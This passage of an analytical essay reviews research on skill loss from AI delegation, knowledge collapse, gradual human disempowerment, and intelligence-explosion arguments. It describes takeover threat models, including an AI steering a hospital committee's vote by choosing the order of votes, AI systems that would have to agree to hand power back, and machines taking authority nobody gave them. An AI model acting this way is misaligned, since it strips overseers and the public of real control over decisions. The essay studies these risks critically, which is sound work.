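Modelling a doctor as having a single skill is crude. When Huang and Vishnoi simulated two skills, they still found two outcomes, but they didn't let people use the time they saved to practise something else, which may matter a lot. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies which found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. A model in which delegation always erodes skill would have predicted the opposite. Perhaps calculators gave students more time to understand the problems, and an AI that also solves the problems might not.

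The people in the model also respond to recent results and never consider what delegation will do to their skill. Huang and Vishnoi represent foresight as an extra loss from delegating. If doctors add 0.21 to the stronger machine's loss of 0.04, they treat it like the weaker machine, and the tipping point rises from 0.11 back to 0.33.

But the person who decides how much to delegate may not be the one who loses the skill. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) discusses the "augmentation trap" described by Caosun and Aral, in which AI leaves workers worse off over their lifetimes than they would have been without it. This can happen when a manager plans less far ahead than the worker or ignores what the skill is worth to the worker, and the manager may be making no mistake by their own standards.

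People can also overestimate the machine, as Dennett feared. If doctors believe that a machine with skill 0.5 has skill 0.8, a doctor with skill 0.6 would pass more and more cases to it, even though the doctor is more skilled.

Huang and Vishnoi tested most of these variations by simulation, and they say their model describes kinds of behaviour, not real quantities. The numbers in the example illustrate how the loop works, but a hospital can't use them to work out how much its doctors may safely delegate.

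### The claim of a threshold at 0.85

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models a similar loop and adds social pressure, so people delegate more when others do. Park, Kim and Han report that human skill collapses once AI capability passes about 0.85 on a scale where 1 is full human competence. In their simulations, average skill ended at 0.59 when AI capability was 0.85, at 0.16 when it was 0.90 and at 0.05 when it was 0.95.

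There are good reasons to doubt this threshold. In the model's equations, the state of full skill and no delegation stays stable until AI capability reaches 1. The figure of 0.85 comes from simulations of 100 people who all start with a skill of about 0.8. A machine at 0.75 is worse than these people from the start and one at 0.90 is better, so a sharp change in outcome somewhere in between isn't surprising. Park and colleagues attribute the early collapse to random fluctuations, which may be part of the explanation. But their supplementary results show that the outcome can depend on starting skill, which they did not vary when they tested the threshold's robustness. They varied five other features, using different baseline values, and in three of those tests the threshold stayed above 0.85.

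They placed real systems on the scale by dividing AI scores on four tests by human scores. GPT-4 came out at 0.86 in March 2023, or 0.83 with a lower estimate of its bar exam result, so which side of the supposed cliff it was on depends on which estimate is used. Exam scores are also a poor measure of how much of a doctor's job a system can do.

The paper's main empirical support is its model's fit to mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. With three parameters, the model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. Two simpler kinds of curve account for more of the variation, 96.1% and 98.1%, but need 16 and 30 parameters. Park and colleagues' model ranks best of the three on a standard measure that weighs fit against the number of parameters.

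The fit isn't evidence for the threshold. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, so the researchers used each country's internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. They therefore tested only the equation for skill, not the half of the loop in which people delegate more because the machine does better. Many other things also changed in schools as countries went online, and the fit can't separate their effects from the effects of delegation.

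Park and colleagues also matched their model to declines in skill among students, doctors, pilots and users of satellite navigation. In each case they chose one rate of forgetting to reproduce one observed decline, which almost any model of decay could do. For the pilots, they treated a 38% failure rate on a task as a 38% loss of skill, although these are different quantities. They acknowledge that the threshold is a hypothesis from their model and that nobody has observed it.

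### Sensible choices that use up shared knowledge

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, people harm their own future performance. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe a loop in which people harm others instead, so even someone with perfect foresight would take part. They argue that a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge about the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. Doctors who work through a difficult case learn about their patient and add a little to the profession's general knowledge, but they gain almost nothing personally from that addition.

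Suppose an AI system now gives each doctor good advice about each patient. The doctors sensibly make less effort, and today's patients do no worse. But the profession learns less, while new diseases and treatments keep making old knowledge out of date. If X is the accuracy of general knowledge, it changes from one period to the next as follows:

1/(next X) = 1/(X + what people contribute) + Σ²

Σ² measures how much the world changes. When general knowledge, X, starts at 4 and Σ² is 0.1, X falls to about 2.9 in one period if nobody contributes, and people must contribute about 2.7 to keep it at 4. As X falls, advice about a particular patient and the doctor's own effort to understand the case both become less useful, so doctors make even less effort.

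Whether knowledge collapses depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. In the model, an effort e costs e^α/α, and people respond more strongly to changes in the reward when α is close to 1. Once general knowledge is very scarce, halving X reduces the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. With α = 1.5, people only halve their effort, so knowledge recovers, but with α = 1.2 they cut it by more than four-fifths and knowledge disappears. Below the threshold of α = 1.25, more accurate AI enlarges the range of starting points that lead to collapse, and sufficiently accurate AI makes collapse certain.

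This is a strange reason to make AI less accurate. MIT's Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a policy that would temporarily ban AI agents while people rebuild shared knowledge, then permanently cap the AI's accuracy. A hospital that followed this policy would knowingly give today's patients worse advice for the sake of future patients. In the model, better ways of pooling what people learn always help and don't require this sacrifice, so they seem like a better place to start.

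The prediction of collapse depends on how much AI use reduces the work people do that adds to general knowledge, and nobody has measured this. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that professional norms and curiosity may keep people working at hard problems even when an AI could answer them. People might also spend the time they save on problems that add more to general knowledge. The best evidence for the loop comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. The number of questions fell by about a quarter, compared with similar sites, in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. But programmers may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company websites, where researchers can't count them.

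Acemoglu and colleagues' basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is untrue of systems that solve open problems in mathematics. In an extension where AI does add some, knowledge no longer falls to zero, but the feedback loop remains as long as AI can't fully replace human effort. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each generation in the model makes a single choice and doesn't overlap with the next, and argues that overlap would change the results about stability. A hospital where senior doctors teach trainees for decades might lose knowledge more slowly, if those doctors still have it themselves.

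### Data that could test the loop

A fall in unaided skill after AI is introduced, as in the Polish colonoscopy study, is not enough to confirm the loop, because skill in the model also falls when delegation is fixed. Researchers would have to track both how much people delegate and how well they perform alone, and test whether each affects the other.

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose giving people regular "AI-off" tests and dividing the change in each person's unaided score by the time between tests. The hospital should choose the test cases at random, because doctors who pick their own may keep the easy ones and look more skilled than they are. With enough of these scores and a record of how many cases each doctor delegates, researchers could estimate Δ and κ and locate the dividing curve.

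They could then test the model's most distinctive prediction, that early habits have lasting effects. A hospital might randomly choose half of its new doctors to get the AI immediately, give it to the rest after a year of independent practice, and then treat both groups alike. If the groups had the same skill and delegated equally five years later, the loop would probably be weak. If some doctors had drifted towards full delegation and others away from it, depending on how they started, that would be strong evidence for the loop.

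Researchers could also take the AI away and measure how quickly people regain their skills. In Park and colleagues' model, people who have lost nearly all their skill recover extremely slowly, because new learning builds on existing skill. People usually relearn old skills quickly, which already counts against this part of the model. To test Acemoglu and colleagues' model, researchers would need to measure how much people reduce their effort as AI advice improves, and whether what they still learn reaches anyone else.

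### How much practice a quota should require

A practice quota requires people to do a minimum share of their work without AI. This limits p, and a strict enough limit breaks the loop. A doctor who may delegate at most 30% of cases will eventually become more skilled than the machine with skill 0.5 and then choose to delegate less. The limit would have to be below 11% for the machine with skill 0.8, which would leave little of the machine's benefit.

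A weaker quota can still preserve some skill, but how much depends on how fast people forget. If doctors must do 20% of cases themselves and leave the rest to the stronger machine, their skill settles at 0.11 when Δ is 2 and at 0.71 when Δ is 0.1. Nobody can use this model to calculate the right quota for diagnosis until someone measures Δ for that task.

Park and colleagues report that a 20% quota preserves 92% more capability than no quota. In their simulation, skill starts at about 0.8 and falls to 0.31 with the 20% quota, compared with 0.16 without one. Even a 40% quota leaves it at 0.53. If anything like this is true of doctors, working one day a week without AI would not keep them fit to take over.

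Workers may also need more practice as the AI improves. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm deciding how much to keep workers involved in work an AI could do alone. Workers get independent practice when the AI fails. If they learn and forget at equal rates, the firm has to keep them involved in about 83% of the work when the AI fails one time in five, and in about 95% when it fails one time in twenty. This resembles Bainbridge's final irony, though the firm can at least see in advance how much involvement will be needed.

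A uniform quota would probably suit trainees worst. Under Huang and Vishnoi's approximation, someone with a skill of 0.7 who uses the weaker machine can start by delegating about half of their cases and still end with full skill. The limit is about 24% for someone at 0.4 and about 6% for someone at 0.2. The exact figures mean little, but if the loop exists, the hospital should require the most independent work at the start of a doctor's career and relax this only as their unaided results improve.

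## How many small delegations could add up to a loss of collective control

Even if a hospital can no longer switch off its diagnostic system, people still run the society around it. Voters can change the law, staff can strike, and patients can complain to a regulator. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose this wider influence too, through many ordinary decisions to replace human work with AI, even if no machine tries to seize power.

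Each handover makes sense by itself, as in Dennett's first premise. The drift argument that Joy took from Kaczynski relied on decisions becoming too complex for people, but Kulveit and colleagues rely mainly on institutions no longer needing people.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work, consent and attention.
2. AI can increasingly supply what people used to supply, so these institutions need people less.
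3. Competition rewards the companies and governments that replace people faster.
4. People who lose influence in one sphere find it harder to defend their influence in the others.
5. So people could lose influence over all of them, perhaps permanently.

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but they also do so without trying. Shops stock what customers want and can afford, and a government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for work has stayed at around 60% of national income for over a century.

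### From the payroll to the ballot box

Suppose a country raises 100 units of tax a year, 60 from wages and 40 from company profits. Its hospitals, insurers and law firms then replace most of their staff with AI because it is cheaper. Ten years later, wages bring in 10 units and profits bring in 110, mostly from AI companies. The government is richer, but only about 8% of its revenue comes from people's work, so a general strike that would once have threatened more than half of its income would now threaten very little of it.

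The AI companies ask for looser rules on AI in hospitals, and ministers are more afraid of losing the companies' taxes than of angering the remaining nurses. Most voters still support the rules, but they get much of their news from the same companies' AI assistants, which often blame the rules for long waiting lists. Support gradually falls, the government relaxes the rules, and the hospitals replace more staff with AI.

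Paying everyone a basic income might keep people comfortable, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would shift the problem from the economy to the state, because people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them.

They call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people live well but their share of influence shrinks. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose communities are marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

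The argument is hard to test while the process is under way. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified projection in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. A decade of rising pay therefore wouldn't refute their argument, but it wouldn't support it either, because many theories that are more optimistic also predict rising pay.

### Whether being needed protected people

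Institutions often served people badly long before AI. Plantation owners depended completely on the people they enslaved and treated them appallingly, so being needed doesn't guarantee decent treatment. It may not be necessary either, because many states support people who will never work again. Laws, rights and moral beliefs may have protected people more than their usefulness did, and these could outlast that usefulness.

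Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have done terrible things to their members, but argue that the need for people limited how bad things could get. Even a dictator needs police officers who obey, and a regime that lets too many of its people starve may eventually collapse. If machines replaced the police and the army, there would be no officers or soldiers to refuse an order to shoot. Pensioners are also a weaker counterexample than they seem, because they vote and have relatives whose work the state needs.

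The nearest thing to evidence comes from rentier states, which rely more on income such as oil revenue than on taxes from their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that such governments can become more independent of their people. Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently survive a government becoming somewhat less dependent on its citizens, which is a reason to strengthen them before AI does most of the work. But oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so we can't infer from them what would happen to a state that needed neither.

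### Shares and votes

People might do no work and still own the companies and elect the government, since dividends and votes don't depend on being useful. This is a serious objection to the idea that people would lose influence once institutions stopped needing their labour.

Kulveit and colleagues agree that owners could stay rich for a time, but doubt they would stay in charge. Markets could move too fast for owners to follow, so they would leave the decisions to AI. Like Aghion and Tirole's shareholders, they would keep formal authority but have limited control. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital doesn't preserve power during rapid growth. England's landed aristocrats, for example, began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

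But the aristocrats lost out to other people, so their example shows only that old owners can fall behind new ones. Many also stayed comfortable, which fits relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment. A more basic problem with relying on ownership is that many people own very little.

Elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means. Citizens would still choose the politicians, and the politicians would have formal authority, but AI systems would have largely shaped their decisions. A government that no longer needed its citizens' taxes or cooperation would also risk less by taking away their rights.

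This reply describes a danger but doesn't show that votes would stop working. As long as votes were counted honestly and officials carried out the result, voters could elect a party that promised to tax AI companies heavily or to keep human judges. Votes seem to protect people better than shares do, because everyone has a vote. They also need more protection, because a government can abolish an election much more easily than it can make its people useful again.

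### Agreeing on limits

Rules can stop companies from doing what competition rewards. Many countries ban child labour, although a factory might save money by employing children. Companies and states could similarly agree that people must keep making certain decisions, and then no company would lose business to a rival by keeping to the agreement.

Kulveit and colleagues favour such limits but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. Limiting AI means losing some of the value it could produce, and the greater that loss, the more companies gain by getting around the limits. Countries face the same incentive, so if only some of them limit AI, the most powerful economies could be those where people have the least influence.

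That is a good reason to expect limits to come under pressure, but they won't necessarily fail. Competitive pressure also varies widely. A trading firm that waits for human approval may lose money within seconds, while a court that keeps human judges doesn't lose customers to a faster court abroad. So people may be able to keep control of courts, schools and elections for much longer than control of trading.

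### AI on the user's side

AI could also give people more influence. A loyal assistant could read the draft laws and insurance contracts that nobody has time for, help a patient challenge a diagnosis, or negotiate for a trade union. If people had such help in every sphere, losing their economic importance might not weaken their influence elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI "delegates" that would represent people faithfully and keep up with fast-moving competition.

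But they say loyal AI would not be enough. A hospital's system could cut costs, an insurer's could look for reasons to reject claims, and a politician's could find the message that wins the most votes. Each system would be doing what its user wanted, yet patients could still end up with worse care and less say. If the patient can afford one AI agent and the insurer can afford ten thousand, loyal AI may even widen the gap between them.

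The objection therefore succeeds only if people have roughly equal access to good assistants, or if the law gives the weaker side some advantage. People who do have good assistants face a further risk, because a citizen who lets an assistant decide how they vote has handed it effective authority, however loyal it is.

Influence between spheres can protect people, as when states regulate markets and public opinion restrains states, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it can also work against them. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both policy and attitudes to smoking. Many countries did eventually restrict tobacco, though very late, because doctors, voters and judges still had influence of their own. If the argument is right, people would have less of that influence next time.

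### Counting the groups that can decide

All of this would be easier to assess if we could measure how much influence people still have. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American policy research institute, propose a way to do this with a model based on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision.

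The model's central idea is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle a matter if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive on losing any member. Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They describe three ways in which AI can reduce human agency:

- **Human disenfranchisement:** fewer people take part in the decision.
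- **AI enfranchisement:** AI systems gain decision-making power of their own, so winning groups begin to include machines.
- **AI agenda control:** AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

Suppose a hospital's spending committee has five seats and decides by majority. Any three members can win a vote, so there are ten minimal winning groups. If the hospital gives some of the seats to AI systems, there are still ten such groups, but their members change. The last column of the table shows how often the AI systems would determine the result if they always voted together and each person were equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others.

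| Human members | All-human winning groups | Mixed winning groups | All-machine winning groups | Votes the machines determine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 38% |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 75% |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 100% |

People's influence falls faster than their share of the seats. The first machine takes a fifth of the seats, but only four of the ten possible three-member majorities are then made up entirely of people. Each human member would also cast the deciding vote 38% of the time, so at this point the machine has no more power than anyone else. With three people and two machines, people still hold most of the seats, but they can outvote the machines only if all three agree, whereas the machines need only one person's vote to win. Machines may well vote together if they are copies of the same model.

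Disenfranchisement can leave fewer people with a say without lowering the share of winning groups that are human. If the hospital shrinks the committee to three people and adds no machines, there are three winning groups of two, all of them human, so the share is still 100%. The model therefore includes the number and size of the groups as well as their membership.

Moon and Boudreaux's model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons people might be unable to leave such a state. The AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. The last two also apply to the hospital that can't switch off its diagnostic system. By itself,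 though, the mathematical description of the end state seems to fit a small group of human rulers just as well.

### Influence without a vote

Boudreaux considers agenda control the subtlest of the three because people never find out about the options that AI has excluded. If an AI system cuts twenty spending proposals to two, the committee can still have five human members and ten all-human winning groups, so counting who can outvote whom would not reveal anything wrong.

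A system can have great influence even if it excludes nothing and only decides the order of the votes. Suppose the committee must choose between a scanner, more nurses and a new clinic, and its members rank them like this:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Scanner | Nurses | Clinic |
| Two | Nurses | Clinic | Scanner |
| One | Clinic | Scanner | Nurses |

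In a vote between two options, the scanner beats the nurses by 3 to 2, the nurses beat the clinic by 4 to 1, and the clinic beats the scanner by 3 to 2. Whichever option the committee chooses, a majority would prefer another. If the system puts the scanner against the nurses first and then puts the winner against the clinic, the clinic wins. If it starts with the nurses and the clinic, the scanner wins, and if it starts with the scanner and the clinic, the nurses win. So a system with no vote could get the result it favoured by choosing the order, as long as it knew the members' preferences and they voted accordingly. This works only when majority preferences form a circle, which won't always happen, and members who noticed what the system was doing could vote tactically or demand a different order.

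Machine advice can also sway people's votes. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people followed bad recommendations 80% of the time. If each member of a five-person committee independently did the same, a majority would follow a bad recommendation about 94% of the time. Real members would discuss the matter, and one sceptic might persuade the others. But the example shows that a machine can effectively make most of a committee's decisions even when every member is human.

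The simple count also treats every group of three as equally important, although some members may never vote together. It gives a vote on the car park the same weight as a vote on intensive care, and it leaves out whoever carries out the decision. If AI systems run the hospital's purchasing, they may determine what a vote for "more nurses" means in practice.

Boudreaux suggests watching other trends that would reveal some of what the count misses, including how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI system handles one task or many. An override rate is hard to interpret by itself, but a steady fall in the time people have for each decision would be a warning sign in almost any setting.

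### How 272 experts ranked the risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to compare 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, with three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts answered anonymously, saw the group's ratings and reasons, and could then revise their answers. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

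The five most severe risks were dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information. Loss of human agency and autonomy was not among them. It was also outside the top five when all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, so at most about 22% of them picked it. Even so, assuming governments and companies took sensible, cost-effective precautions, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for each of the 24 risks, including this one.

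The ranking counts only slightly against Kulveit and colleagues. Five years is a short time for a gradual process, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine catastrophic harm from an attack than from slow social change. One expert picked loss of agency as a top concern because people would probably neglect it while they could still prevent the worst. Competition and the concentration of power, which both ranked in the top five, are also important to the argument for gradual disempowerment, so someone who feared the whole process could reasonably have expressed that fear under either heading.

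The category was defined broadly, and included handing key decisions to AI, feeling disempowered and becoming "cognitively enfeebled". One expert was thinking partly of suicides linked to emotional reliance on chatbots. Another mentioned gradual disempowerment by name and put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, or 5% with precautions. Averaging such different answers does not give an estimate of how likely people are to lose control of their institutions.

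The experts may also have been unusually worried, because many had volunteered for a survey about AI risk. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The study is therefore better evidence of which risks concern specialists most than of how large those risks are.

### A minimum number of people

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes settings such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. The effect of such a requirement depends on its wording. In the five-member committee, a rule that every decisive coalition must include a person would still allow two machines, which could decide 75% of the votes. For people to be able to win without the machines even when one person disagrees, at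 least four members must be human.

The hospital could instead require every proposal to win a majority of the human members as well as a majority of the whole committee. On a committee of three people and two machines, the machines could then no longer pass a proposal with only one person's support, but they could still block a proposal that two of the three people wanted.

A rule about seats is easy to check, but it guarantees only formal authority. A hospital could fill the seats with people who approve whatever the system recommends, which would create the false comfort that Green fears from oversight rules. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making and keep the expertise to do so. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. These audits could make a seat rule more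 meaningful if they tested what the people in those seats actually do.

Competition makes any such rule harder to enforce. Suppose a hospital can save $10 million a year by secretly letting the system decide while people just sign. If inspectors catch one such hospital in five each year, the fine has to exceed $50 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. If better AI raises the saving to $30 million, the fine has to exceed $150 million, or inspectors have to catch more of these hospitals. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue and using some of the money to subsidise human participation, which would reduce the saving and therefore the incentive to cheat.

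Between countries, there is usually no inspector who can impose a fine. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study, notes that most current legislation works within countries, not across them. It also explains that voluntary restraint is unlikely to be enough, because a developer that slows down for safety loses ground to its competitors while everyone shares the benefit.

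In November 2026, the British government called for an international agreement that humans keep control of AI. An agreement could help with this problem, because a country would have less reason to fear falling behind if its rivals accepted the same limits. Governments can already cooperate on the evidence. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reviews what is known about the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). But a country that kept slower human decisions in its army or its economy would give up an advantage, which helping with a review does not require.

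Checking compliance would also be difficult. Foreign inspectors could count the people on a committee, but they could hardly tell whether those people understood what they approved, or which options a machine had already removed. Countries might do better to start with commitments that others can check, such as publishing the results of regular drills without AI. These results would show whether people could still take over, though they would not prove that people were in control.

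Governments have a selfish reason to keep such an agreement, since leaders who hand their decisions to machines lose power too. But leaders can want control over AI without wanting their citizens to have any. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI officials would appeal to some governments because, unlike human officials, they would not challenge authority out of personal conviction. A ruler with an automated army could truthfully say that a human was in control. To protect everyone else, the agreement would have to specify how many people must share that control and how the rest can remove them.

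## What delegation implies for claims that machines will surpass human intelligence

People could gradually lose control of their institutions to machines of ordinary ability. The most famous prediction about AI is that machines will become far more intelligent than people, and many who believe it assume that people will then lose control. Whether machines will surpass people and whether people would then lose control are separate questions, and how much people delegate affects both.

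### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

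Quotations often leave out the end of that sentence. The longer version on Bookmate includes Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". So he expected people to learn how to control a superior machine from the machine itself, and didn't assume they would lose control to it. Nor was he warning against building one, since he says in another quotation, collected by organism.earth, that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

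In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument more carefully. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI, probably within centuries.
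2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
4. So there will be AI++.

All of this holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention.

For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a kind of machine, which people should eventually be able to simulate. He also argued that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The second premise relies on the fact that people can usually improve a method that works. For example, they can give a learning program a better learning rule, although a more accurate simulation of a brain would not be more intelligent.

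The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. But Chalmers accepted that returns might diminish. If the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started instead of exploding.

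Some people doubt that intelligence is a single thing that can be measured. Chalmers replied that the argument for machines surpassing human intelligence needs only some ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming, and that other abilities might grow along with it. He listed doing science, being happy and taking over the world among the abilities people care about, and said that whether each would grow was a substantive question. So machines could become vastly better at programming without becoming equally good at taking control.

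The third premise also involves delegation. A machine that could design its successor still needs computers, data and time to run experiments, and at first people decide whether it gets them. Chalmers counts a refusal as a defeater, so his conclusion is compatible with people deciding not to let the process run.

### Dennett's reply to Chalmers

Dennett (2012), *The Mystery of David Chalmers*, was a reply in the same journal, mostly about consciousness. In a passage that Goebel (2025), *Dualism (5)*, quotes at length, Dennett called thinking about the singularity "a singularly imprudent pastime" because it drew attention away from people's dependence on the Internet. He asked how hospitals would update their records, and how oil companies would get fuel to local distributors, if the Internet crashed. His 2015 argument about misplaced authority grew out of the same worry.

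Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered the charge of imprudence by saying that one topic can be more important than another without making the other unimportant. He thought that if there were even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave thousands to think about the Internet and millions about the environment. This is a good answer to the charge, but it doesn't reduce the risk of depending on the Internet.

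According to Chalmers, Dennett's only concrete objection was that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too human-centred. Chalmers replied that such a measure would still capture something people care about, and he seems right to conclude that Dennett gave no reason to deny any of the premises.

Dennett came closer to giving one when he and Chalmers met on stage in New York in 2019. He agreed that superintelligence is possible in principle but compared it to a bridge across the Atlantic, which is also possible but which nobody will build because it isn't worth the money (transcript in Brockman 2019, *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*). In Chalmers's scheme, this is a defeater. Dennett wanted "smart tools", not artificial colleagues, because a tool can't take moral responsibility for a decision.

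Chalmers called this a beautiful vision but doubted that it was realistic. He said that Tesla's cars at first showed the driver a route, and that Tesla later added a button that let the car follow it. Armies, traders and scientists, he argued, would have even stronger incentives to let machines act on their own advice. Dennett answered that if this was inevitable, "we're in for a very bad future indeed". By then the two mostly agreed about what machines could become, but disagreed about whether people would refuse to give them autonomy.

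### Better than people, or in charge of them

A machine can be better than people without having any authority, and it can have authority without being better.

| | People keep the authority | People cede the authority |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine is better** | A chess program can beat any grandmaster, but the grandmaster uses it only to prepare and chooses every move in the match | The hospital's system diagnoses more accurately than its doctors, and no doctor looks at the case |
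| **The machine is not better** | A translator corrects a program's clumsy draft before sending it to a client | A crude rule discharges patients at night without asking a doctor |

We can't tell whether people have ceded authority to a machine just from knowing that it is better than they are, nor can we be sure how good it is just from knowing that they have ceded authority to it. Dennett saw the danger in the bottom right of the table, where people cede authority to a machine that is not better than they are. The program that measured patients' need by their past spending is a real example.

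Sienicki and Sienicki define the capability–control gap as G = C<sub>AI</sub> − C<sub>control</sub>, where C<sub>AI</sub> is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences and C<sub>control</sub> is people's combined ability to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems. The formula doesn't include human intelligence. The gap can widen while the machine stays the same, for instance because a hospital dismisses the people who could check it. The formula compares the right quantities for a question about control, but neither has an agreed scale, so nobody can calculate G. A wider gap may also still be safe.

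The two questions affect each other. A better machine gives people more reason to give it authority and less reason to check what it does. A sufficiently capable machine might also take authority that nobody gave it, which would move a case from the table's left column to the right without any human decision.

### Which people the machine is better than

"AI surpasses doctors" can mean several things, depending on which doctors take the test and whether they can use the AI during it. Suppose a hospital introduces a diagnostic system and never updates it, and its doctors slowly lose skill. A similar hospital never uses AI.

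| Who takes the test | At the start | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | 70 | 70 |
| Doctors who use the AI, tested without it | 75 | 65 |
| Doctors who use the AI, tested with it | 80 | 72 |
| Doctors at the hospital without AI | 75 | 75 |

The AI has not improved, but it has gone from five points behind the first hospital's unaided doctors to five points ahead because they got worse. It is still behind the doctors who never used AI. The first hospital's doctors do better with the AI than without it, but they now do worse than if the hospital had never bought it.

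Comparing the AI with doctors who have never used AI shows whether it exceeds human ability. Testing doctors who have come to depend on the AI, but are now working without it, shows whether the hospital could take the work back. Comparing doctors who use the AI with the AI alone shows whether the doctors still add anything. The AI usually improves over the same period. Suppose its score rises from 70 to 90 while the doctors' score falls from 75 to 65. The AI goes from five points behind to 25 ahead, and 10 of those 30 points come from the doctors' decline.

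Chalmers avoided part of this problem by fixing the human baseline at the standards of his own time, so a machine can't become AI+ just because people get worse. But he also counted minds extended by technology as artificial, so a capable enough team of doctor and machine would count as AI+. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, does roughly the opposite, treating the use of tools as part of human ability. The same doctor using the same computer could therefore count as AI surpassing humans under Chalmers's definition and as improved human ability under Narayanan and Kapoor's.

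*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding AI helped when people were better than the AI, but adding people usually made the result worse when the AI was better. Combinations did better at creating things than at making decisions.

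Those experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because their AI systems were much weaker than today's and many of the tasks were simple classifications. The trial of doctors with GPT-4 fits the pattern, because GPT-4 did better alone than doctors did with its help. Shaw and Nave's puzzles fit it less well, because people with the chatbot averaged about 51%, very slightly better than people or the chatbot alone. Some experts add much more. In October 2026 the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified a proof that an Anthropic model had produced and strengthened its result.

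People seem to improve on a machine's work when they can tell which parts of it are good. They are likely to lose this ability if they let the machine do everything, so a finding that doctors add nothing could be a result of delegation as well as an argument for it.

### What AI had achieved by December 2026

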